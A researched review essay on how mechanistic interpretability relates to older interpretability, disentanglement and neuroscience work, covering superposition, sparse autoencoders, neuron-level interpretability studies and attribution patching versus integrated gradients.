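# Connecting mechanistic interpretability with wider interpretability research and neuroscience

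## The recommendation and the separate communities behind it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which the network learns from examples and no programmer chooses. Engineers can read every weight and still not know why the network labels one photograph a dog and the next a wolf. Interpretability research in general tries to explain why networks behave as they do, and it is older than its mechanistic branch. Computational linguists and computer vision researchers were looking inside networks, and neuroscientists inside brains, before anyone called this work "mechanistic".

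In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) of the University of Amsterdam urged mechanistic interpretability researchers to adopt the terms and results of older fields instead of reinventing them. Whether that advice is sound depends on what the older fields offer and on how the groups came to be separate. A split over method calls for a different remedy from one that arose because researchers did not know each other.

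### Basic concepts

An activation is the number that a unit in a network produces for a given input. In a network that sorts photographs, one unit might produce a high number for a picture with fur in it and a number near zero for an empty street. The activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form a vector, which is like an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, such as the colour red. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in that space, so a redder picture gives an arrow that reaches further in the "red" direction.

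A unit, or neuron, is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts rather than standing for one feature. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to separate these features. It is trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, much as a musician might pick out the few piano notes that make up a chord.

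Probes and attribution methods are older tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Attribution methods score how much each input, training example or internal component contributed to an output. Their best-known product is the saliency map, a heat map that highlights, for example, the pixels in a photograph that contributed most to the answer "dog".

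Activation patching tests cause and effect directly by replacing an internal activation with its value from another run and observing how the output changes. In Bereska and Gavves's example, the researcher stores a language model's activations as it processes "Colosseum in Rome", then inserts one of them while the model processes "Eiffel Tower in Paris". If the prediction changes from Paris to Rome, the component that produced that activation matters for the location.

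A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once and the word "Mrs" comes up again, many language models will continue with "Dalloway". They do this with a small circuit in which one component finds the earlier "Mrs" and another picks out the word that followed it.

### What Bereska and Gavves ask for

Bereska and Gavves make the recommendation in their review's future directions, under the heading "Integrating with Existing Literature". They write that mechanistic interpretability should embrace existing work in order to mature, "using established terminology rather than reinventing the wheel". They support this with one example, which they credit to the researcher Stephen Casper. Mainstream AI researchers speak of distributed representations, in which many units jointly encode a concept, and aim for disentangled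 representations, in which each dimension corresponds to one independent factor of variation in the data. Bereska and Gavves say that mechanistic papers discuss the same phenomenon as polysemanticity and superposition. Separate vocabularies make collaboration harder. With a shared vocabulary, someone working on disentanglement might solve a mechanistic problem without having heard of it. Bereska and Gavves call such contributions "accidental".

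They then name the neighbouring fields from which they expect new methods, metrics, benchmarks and theory:

- compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns, given that most of the unknowns are zero;
- modularity, the building of networks from separable parts;
- adversarial robustness, resistance to inputs that an attacker has crafted to cause errors;
- continual learning, the learning of new tasks without forgetting old ones;
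- network compression, the shrinking of networks with little loss of performance;
- neurosymbolic reasoning, which combines networks with explicit rules;
- program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs;
- trojan detection, the search for hidden behaviour that someone has planted through the training data;
- causal representation learning, which tries to recover the causes behind the data.

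Bereska and Gavves only mention some of these fields, but give reasons for including others. Program synthesis and neurosymbolic research already have techniques for turning a network into a decision tree or a symbolic graph, which is close to reverse engineering it. Causal representation learning could help to identify causal relations between neurons or layers. Trojans are useful for testing interpretability methods, because a researcher who has planted one can check whether a method finds it. Bereska and Gavves wanted such a test because there were few examples of models deceiving of their own accord when they wrote. They concede that trojans are an imperfect match for deception, since a trojan usually changes behaviour at once, whereas deception can be gradual and at first entirely internal. They also link robustness to interpretability, since more interpretable models tend to resist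 attacks better and models hardened against attack are often easier to interpret.

The passage gives an example of duplicated vocabulary but none of mechanistic researchers rediscovering a known result. It also does not discuss attribution, probing or neuroscience, which Bereska and Gavves cover elsewhere in the review. In an early section, they sort interpretability into four paradigms: behavioural, attributional, concept-based (which includes probing) and mechanistic. In a later section on research problems, they recommend combining observational methods such as probing with interventions such as activation patching, because a probe can show how a network encodes information but not whether the network uses it. They use neuroscience mostly as an analogy, comparing the turn towards network internals with psychology's move from behaviourism to cognitive neuroscience. They also list it, with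 physics and systems biology, among the sources the mechanistic approach draws on. Applying the recommendation to attribution, probing and neuroscience is a reasonable extension of what the passage says.

For further detail, they refer readers to *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Casper also co-authored. It reviews over 300 works on "inner" interpretability, meaning methods that explain a network's internal parts. Räuker and colleagues sort these methods by the part they explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or whole-layer representations) and by whether they are applied during or after training. They also connect the literature to adversarial robustness, continual learning, modularity, network compression and the study of the human visual system, and believed they were the first to survey several of these connections.

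Some of these links are much stronger than others. The survey by Räuker and colleagues cites dozens of papers for the link to robustness. In continual learning, a neuron reserved for one task comes with a ready-made interpretation, though Räuker and colleagues admit that researchers in that area had not been trying to improve interpretations. The survey covers the visual system only briefly, mainly through a finding that convolutional networks become more robust when they imitate some of its properties. It includes probing, with warnings about what probing can show, but excludes attribution to inputs. Even the work that Bereska and Gavves rely on therefore leaves out a large part of the older interpretability literature.

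### How the communities came apart

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) is the fullest account of the split, a history by two researchers who had both published in the older field of natural language processing (NLP). By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of the linguistic structure inside recurrent networks, the language models of the time. They founded the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences, gave interpretability its own conference track. These researchers trained probes for grammar, linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax, and argued over whether attention maps, which show how strongly a model weighs each word when processing another, explain anything. They validated some of their findings with causal interventions.

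The word "mechanistic" came from computer vision, where the dominant interpretability method was the saliency map, which was attracting a good deal of scepticism by 2020. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that began in March 2020. He has since confirmed that he meant to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. This was a new programme within computer vision, but the series moved on to language models in 2021, after several of its researchers had gone to the AI company Anthropic. Many other researchers also turned to language models as those models improved. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods in language-model research "represented a direct continuation of the existing field", but that the newcomers did not engage with that field.

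Part of the reason was social. Many of the new researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They were drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models would lower the risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Most NLP researchers did not read the forums, and the reading lists in popular beginners' guides began with work from 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could learn the field without encountering earlier work.

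For example, an influential guide to the field by Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, attributed activation patching to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. The guide counted patching as mechanistic but classified the 2022 paper as non-mechanistic.

Saphra and Wiegreffe set out to explain this sort of muddle, and they find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The narrow technical meaning covers research that identifies causal mechanisms among a network's internal representations, while the broad technical meaning covers any study of the internals. The narrow cultural meaning covers work by members of the mechanistic community, whatever its method, and the broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research, especially on language models. A 2017 study in which NLP researchers trained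 a probe for parts of speech, but tested nothing causally, is mechanistic in both broad senses and neither narrow one. Some theorists want a stricter standard, a complete causal path from input to output. The "Mrs Dalloway" circuit would fail this standard because it doesn't explain how the model recognises that a pattern is repeating.

Friction became public when mechanistic researchers began to submit to academic conferences. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticized a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on controlling language models through their internal representations. He complained that it ignored about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others called particular results "not new". These are social media posts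 collected by two members of the community that felt slighted, and they are better evidence of resentment than of wasted effort. The boundary between the communities was also loose enough that Bereska and Gavves classify the approach of Zou and colleagues as concept-based interpretability, outside the mechanistic paradigm.

Funding and enthusiasm then narrowed the divide between the two communities, which argument had not done. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving where it does most good, distributed millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A training scheme called MATS brought in researchers from outside machine learning, and prospective doctoral students asked specifically to study the subject. As more NLP researchers adopted the label, it acquired its broadest meaning. Speakers from the older community appeared at mechanistic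 workshops, and BlackboxNLP held a panel on the divide in 2023. The technical distinction that had justified the name was also becoming less clear, since gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, had returned as a mechanistic tool.

### How far they have merged

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November 2026, has authors from both sides. They include Saphra and NLP researchers such as Hassan Sajjad and Yanai Elazar, as well as Fazl Barez, who helped to organise a mechanistic workshop in 2024. The survey describes research communities that were once scattered and have increasingly converged under one term, and it traces current methods to work from well before 2020. It says that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Work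 on circuits in language models resembles efforts in the 1990s to extract finite-state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed set of states, from recurrent networks. Disputes over attention maps repeat earlier ones over saliency.

Researchers who agree on the field's ancestry still define its terms differently. In their survey, Barez and colleagues limit mechanistic analysis to work that engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims, which is close to the narrow technical meaning, yet they count much earlier, non-causal work as part of the field's history. They also complain that "concept", "feature" and "mechanistic interpretability" still lack clear and consistent use. They define a feature, the field's central term, as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. In a survey two years earlier, Bereska and Gavves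 defined a feature as a unit that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, and offered as an alternative whatever a network would assign to a single neuron if it had neurons to spare.

The venues overlap but have not merged. The proceedings of BlackboxNLP (2025) list mechanistic interpretability first among the workshop's topics, and one of the talks presented a software library for finding circuits, co-written by Jack Lindsey. Lindsey is also listed as an Anthropic researcher in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint agenda by people from AI companies, non-profit groups and universities. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a community-wide comparison of mechanistic methods run by the NLP workshop. The call for papers of BlackboxNLP (2026) invites both mechanistic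 work and techniques from neuroscience.

Meanwhile, the mechanistic community has kept its own workshop. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) proposed a third edition for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, after the second drew over 600 people. The organisers of the second edition, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), welcomed any paper that helps to understand networks through their internal states. This is the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic interpretability", and it would include most of the NLP community's interpretability work since 2016.

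Citation habits are harder to check. The 2026 reproducibility challenge at BlackboxNLP cites two LessWrong posts beside conference papers, so at least one academic venue now treats forum research as literature. Nobody seems to have counted whether mechanistic interpretability researchers cite older NLP work more than they used to, and a count would be difficult. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) tried to survey the field by keyword, but some researchers work on related topics without knowing the label, and the search also picked up papers about mechanistic models in medicine.

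The evidence on methods is better. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on what language models know about syntax, classified 140 mechanistic papers, largely by Bereska and Gavves's own scheme. Even among these papers, probing and behavioural tests were the two most common methods. Syntax is a core topic for the NLP community, so these methods probably make up a smaller share of mechanistic work on other topics.

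Critics of the separation say that it wastes work, because researchers who do not know the older literature repeat its experiments and mistakes. Defenders answer that new terms and aims can lead to questions that the established fields were not asking. Sceptics of the neuroscience link say that mechanistic interpretability already inherits ideas from neuroscience and would gain little from borrowing more. Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field inherits nearly all its concepts and methods from neuroscience.

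## Whether superposition is disentanglement under another name

The main support for the argument about wasted work is an example that Bereska and Gavves credit to Stephen Casper. In 2023 Casper argued that researchers who study interpretability for the sake of AI safety had given new names, polysemanticity and superposition, to a problem that other machine learning researchers already called entanglement. In an entangled representation, the opposite of a disentangled one, each neuron mixes several of the factors behind the data. If Casper is right, people working on superposition can draw on a decade of methods and negative results. His claim is also definite enough to check with a little geometry.

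### Casper's case and the replies

Casper's evidence is a chronology. He traces the term "entanglement" in deep learning to a 2012 review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and the rough idea to at least 2007. In 2016, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues studied the vectors that represent words in language software and wrote that a polysemous word, one with several meanings, holds those meanings in "superposition". In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons in an image model that detect unrelated things. In 2020, they called such neurons polysemantic and also used the word "superposition". Casper says entanglement was by then a much more standard term, yet the 2020 article mentioned that literature once and cited nothing from it. He grants that Olah's group knew the work and that a 2022 paper on superposition discussed it far more thoroughly.

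Casper thought this was harmful because two groups ended up working on one problem under two names, and the newer vocabulary may have cut a generation of researchers off from older results. His most concrete example is the softmax linear unit, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022 to make neurons easier to interpret. It makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that a strongly active one suppresses the rest. This kind of lateral inhibition was already a known remedy for entanglement, and the image classifier AlexNet used a form of it in 2012. Casper thought the 2022 paper made the technique look newer than it was. He also pointed to the survey he had written with Räuker and others. One of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and work from the safety community made up a significant part of only four.

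Several readers thought Casper had overstated the case. One said that reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable and that Casper had attacked a weak version of that view. Casper said he knew of no stronger version and asked for one. Another reader said it isn't necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. Casper answered that the different terms had confused and limited him, and that disentanglement research had produced useful methods for building interpretable networks, while the safety community had produced none. The reader replied that such parallel work is normal and that even starting from scratch can advance a field. Isolation is harmful only when it wastes effort or causes confusion, and a critic who alleges this should cite a result that someone presented as new but an earlier paper already contained, or a real case of needless confusion.

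Casper also likened the search for circuits to program synthesis, and called detecting deception almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans. One reader agreed that mechanistic researchers might benefit from reading about program synthesis, but thought it far too strong to say they had been "reinventing" it. Another objected that deception is a fuzzier category than a trojan, because what counts as deception depends on the reasoning behind an action. Casper accepted that studying small mechanisms could prove useful in unforeseen ways, but saw no clear trend towards competitive tools in six years of circuits research.

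Asking for a specific duplicated result seems fair, and the softmax linear unit comes closest to being one. Whether superposition duplicates entanglement depends on what each word describes.

### Mixed axes and too few axes

Suppose that a set of pictures varies in two ways, the size *s* of an object and its brightness *b*, and that a network has two neurons. In a disentangled representation, one neuron's activation is *s* and the other's is *b*. Rotate this representation by 45 degrees and the two activations become

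(*s* + *b*)/√2 and (*s* − *b*)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both factors, so an observer would call them polysemantic. The network has lost no information, since rotating back by 45 degrees restores the original neurons. But it can be hard to know that a rotation is needed. If size and brightness are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with the same spread, their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. The mixed activations are then also independent Gaussians, so no amount of data would reveal the rotation.

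Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a much more general version in 2019. They assume at least two factors, which are independent of one another and have a probability density, and a learner that sees only unlabelled data. They don't restrict how the factors generate the data or what the learner may compute. Under these assumptions, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every coordinate but leave the distribution unchanged. For example, one can stretch each factor's scale until the factor is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. So for any model of the data that uses the true factors, there is another that uses mixed factors and fits equally well. Labels, or further assumptions about the data or the model, can distinguish the two. The researchers also trained over 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and the training settings mattered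 more than the choice of method.

It also helps to assume sparsity, meaning that each factor is zero most of the time. A scatter plot of two sparse factors looks like a plus sign, because usually at most one of them is nonzero. After a 45-degree rotation it looks like an X, and the arms show the factors' directions. Independent component analysis, a technique from the 1990s, uses such departures from the Gaussian shape to recover independent factors from a linear mixture. It can recover them up to their order and scale, provided that no more than one is Gaussian. Locatello's theorem still applies to unrestricted nonlinear mixtures.

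Superposition arises when there are more features than neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in 2022 with very small networks, of which the following is about the simplest. Three features share two neurons, and their directions lie 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. The matrix *W* has these three directions as its columns. The network compresses an input *x* into two activations, *Wx*, and rebuilds the input as ReLU(*WᵀWx*), where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each direction has length 1, and any two of them have a dot product of −½, which gives these results:

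| Input | *WᵀWx* | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly and two at half strength, while three cancel out. Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, then at *p* = ½ the average squared error is 0.56 for this network and 0.5 for one that gives two features a neuron each and ignores the third. At *p* = 0.01 the errors are 0.00015 and 0.01, so the error with superposition is about 66 times smaller.

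No rotation can give each of these three features its own neuron, because a plane has only two axes. This is the main difference from the first example, which had enough neurons and needed only the right rotation. A second difference is that the activations alone cannot determine the features. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three features leaves the activations unchanged. The features can be recovered uniquely if we also know that they are never negative and that at least one is absent. Sparsity helps in the rotation problem, but here recovery is impossible without it or a similar assumption.

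Both problems involve neurons that respond to several things. Neel Nanda's glossary, quoted in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic merely because the features don't line up with them. Casper equates the two problems, which therefore works for polysemanticity, since it is close to what the older literature called entanglement, but not for superposition, which is one possible cause of polysemanticity.

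The closest precedent for superposition is the 2016 work on word meanings, which Casper also listed. Arora and colleagues described several meanings stored as a sum in one vector, and they used sparse coding to separate them with a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, several times the number of dimensions in the vectors. Mechanistic researchers began doing very nearly the same thing to language models in 2023. So there was an overlooked precedent, but it came from research on language and already used the word "superposition".

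Olah gave his own account of the concept's origins in a May 2023 essay on distributed representations, an older term that he argued covers two different ideas. In composition, separate neurons represent separate properties, so a red circle activates the neuron for red and the neuron for circles. In superposition, features share neurons because there are more features than neurons. Composition lets a network handle a red circle even if it has never seen one, while superposition lets it represent more features but causes interference between them. Olah holds that the two are in tension. On this account, "superposition" names an idea that the older term did not distinguish from composition, which is the kind of benefit that Casper's critics claimed for reframing.

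### Sparse autoencoders and their ancestor

In the 1996 paper on sparse coding from which sparse autoencoders descend, Olshausen and Field set out to describe small patches of photographs as combinations of a few elements from a learned dictionary. For a patch *x*, a dictionary *D* and a list of coefficients *s*, their method amounts to minimising

‖*x* − *Ds*‖² + λ Σ|*sᵢ*|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the coefficients that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including the absolute value. Training alternates between searching for the best coefficients for each patch and adjusting the dictionary.

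The standard sparse autoencoder minimises the same quantity, with a network's activations in place of the photograph. It computes the coefficients in one step with a trained encoder, *s* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*), where *E* and *c* are learned, instead of searching for them afresh for each input. This makes it fast enough for billions of activations, but a single step is less powerful than a search. In the three-feature example, a search among non-negative coefficients with at least one zero recovers (1, 1, 0) exactly from the two activations, whereas no encoder of this form gives the right coefficients for every feature alone and every pair. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023), which popularised the method for language models, called the sparse autoencoder a weak dictionary learning algorithm. It argued that the weakness has some merit, since a more powerful search might find features that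 the network itself cannot access.

Mathematicians had also worked out when such a dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions determine a single answer. Broadly, the true dictionary can be recovered, up to the order and scale of its entries, if each input uses few enough entries, no small group of entries can stand in for another, and the data contain enough examples of different combinations. These results usually also assume little noise, a known dictionary size and a search that reaches the true minimum. None of these conditions is guaranteed for language models. Suppose that features 1 and 2 of the earlier example nearly always occur together. Representing the pair with two entries incurs a penalty of 2λ, while using one new entry that points halfway between them incurs only λ. The objective then favours an entry for the combination, even if the network treats the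 two features separately.

Two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their random starting values should therefore agree in part. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the method's known failure modes. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose measured it in January 2025 by matching the entries of dictionaries trained on the same activations. Two dictionaries of 131,000 entries each, trained on a layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features. Sparse autoencoders with the classic penalty agreed better than a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Later in 2025, Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement, for well-chosen designs of the newer type. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose counted close matches while Song and colleagues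 averaged over all matches.

Low agreement means that a single dictionary is a poor inventory of what a network represents. The features need not be spurious, since two dictionaries can each find a different part of a larger set. Casper's argument is stronger here than it is about names. Locatello's group had shown in 2019, in thousands of trained models, how much a learned decomposition can depend on the seed, so anyone who knew that work had good reason to check sparse autoencoders for the same weakness from the start.

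### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts at all?

The two vocabularies share the premise that a typical neuron mixes unrelated things. Nick Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 article with Olah and others, so part of the evidence he rejects is his own. That article presented a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination back out and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit with that structure.

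Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model in those studies, whose last layer had contained almost no interpretable neurons. He modernized the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, and he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in smaller networks represent coarser concepts. For example, a smaller network has one neuron for cars in general where a larger one has several for particular kinds. Under the superposition hypothesis, smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

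The evidence for language models is more tentative. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, a rater at Anthropic gave the median neuron in a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The gap is partly due to better tools and newer models, and partly to a more generous definition of one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who had not seen it develop could reasonably call the first and last unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one defines "one thing" and how many weak activations one includes.

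Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic by looking at what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and updates. They translated these vectors into words and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, adds the same concept, "John", on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel.

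Shone and Dunlap's finding that mixed inputs often lead to a single intelligible output is useful, but it doesn't refute the original observation of polysemanticity. Judged by its inputs, the "John" neuron is still polysemantic, because a hacking tool and an evangelist have little in common beyond the name. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. That looks more like what Olah calls composition than what he calls superposition. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used single neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

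The most detailed measurements come from Cammarata's colleagues, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few specialised blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, though this was a fairly easy test because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

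inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, keeping the same limit of 2.9% on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. An explanation that lists every neuron involved therefore gets longer as models grow, however clean each neuron is. The study leaves the 90% figure untested. Another objection comes from testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*: the results depend on the texts that Goodfire used, and safety research cares most about unusual ones. Jailbreaks, nonsense text and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt would all be harder tests.

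Even if the neuron findings hold up, they do not contradict Locatello's theorem. The theorem concerns a learner that has only data, whereas a language model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons would change what the network computes, so the architecture favours some axes over others. The residual stream has no comparable axes, and superposition may well survive there. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because compression is more necessary in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, add that even a perfect list of features would not remove the accidental connections between them. These connections arise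 because the features communicate through a stream with too few dimensions, and they either do nothing or do harm.

A more radical doubt is whether features are directions, an assumption behind the rotation example, the three-spoked wheel and the sparse autoencoder. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. If a direction had one meaning, adding more of it should only have strengthened the same effect. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors in which each vector steers well towards its own task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated one. A dictionary of directions, whichever field it comes from, cannot by itself predict effects like these.

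## What attribution and probing research already offers

Attribution and probing are a more practical test of the charge of reinvention than disentanglement, because mechanistic researchers use both methods themselves. Other researchers had already spent years finding where these methods fail. If the newer versions fail in the same ways, reading the older papers would have saved some work.

### Attribution patching and the older gradient methods

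Activation patching measures a component's effect directly, but it needs a new run of the model for every component. Researchers looking for a circuit often want to score every connection between components, and even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 connections by one common way of counting. In 2023 Nanda described a shortcut called attribution patching. It takes one run on the original input, one on the altered input, and one backward pass, a calculation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation at once. The gradient is a slope: how fast the output changes as the activation changes. If a patch replaces the activation *a* with *a′*, the estimated effect on the output *f* is

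(*a′* − *a*) × ∂*f*/∂*a*.

This amounts to assuming that the output changes linearly. Computer vision researchers were using nearly the same formula on pixels by 2017. Their version, gradient × input, multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. At least one recent paper, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), merges the two. It traces circuits to edit facts in language models, and it defines attribution patching using the activation itself instead of the change in activation. Apart from the sign, this matches the formula above only if the patch sets the activation to zero. Attribution patching, a fast way of finding circuits, is a saliency method applied to internal components, although Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from saliency maps.

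The formula is known to give wrong estimates when the output saturates. Suppose the output is min(*a*, 1), which rises with *a* until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. Patching the activation from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, a true change of −1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so the estimate is −3 × 0 = 0, and the component looks irrelevant although the whole output depends on it. If the patch instead raises the activation from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 3, three times the true change. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* notes that saturation in a real network can produce broken circuits that lack important intermediate components.

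Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues had addressed this problem for inputs in 2017. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the whole path from one value to the other. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the third of the path below *a* = 1 and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by −3 gives −1, the true change. The result is exact because a curve's average slope times the distance travelled always equals the total change.

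*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), by Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov, brought integrated gradients into circuit discovery. Belinkov is the BlackboxNLP founder who had complained in 2023 about neglect of earlier work, so a member of the older research community introduced the method to the newer one. Hanna and colleagues judged circuits by faithfulness, meaning how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour, rather than by overlap with a known circuit, as researchers had been doing. On many tasks integrated gradients gave more faithful circuits than plain attribution patching, though circuits from exact activation patching sometimes beat both. Integrated gradients also takes much less compute than exact patching. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) follows Hanna's recommendation to average over five points,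 where exact patching would need thousands of runs.

Exact patching may sometimes do better partly because five points are few. In the example, only one of five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) has a slope of 1, so the estimate is −0.6. Uneven changes in activation can also cause error. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that the circuit version moves the model's input gradually from one text to the other and lets the internal activations follow. A component's activation need not change evenly along that path, and when it doesn't, the estimate for that component is no longer guaranteed to be exact. If *a* equalled 3*t*² while the input moved evenly from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0, the gradient would be 1 for about 58% of the way and the estimate would be −1.73.

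Averaging still works in a case where plain attribution patching fails completely. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. With no patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope there is zero for every component and plain attribution patching would score the entire network as irrelevant.

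An older criticism of saliency scores also applies to patching, and it has no remedy. A saliency score depends on the baseline, the value used to represent a missing pixel, and there is no obvious choice between black, grey and a blur. Patching depends just as much on the replacement value. In the example, replacing 3 with 2 has no effect, so the component would again look useless. Circuit researchers usually take the replacement from a matched text, such as "Eiffel Tower in Paris" for "Colosseum in Rome", so the comparison at least has a clear meaning. But *Beyond Patching* points out that every version of the method needs such a pair, and much ordinary text has no natural match.

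### One family of methods or three

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that this overlap is part of a general pattern. Separate communities developed methods for attributing a model's output to its inputs, its training examples and its components. They argue that all three kinds of method rely on the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they attribute the output to.

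| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of a picture and run the model again | Remove an example and retrain | Activation patching |
| Gradients | Saliency maps, integrated gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Influence functions use gradients, rather than retraining, to estimate the effect of removing a training example. The methods in the last row switch many subsets of inputs, examples or components on and off, fit a weighted sum to the results, and use the weights as scores.

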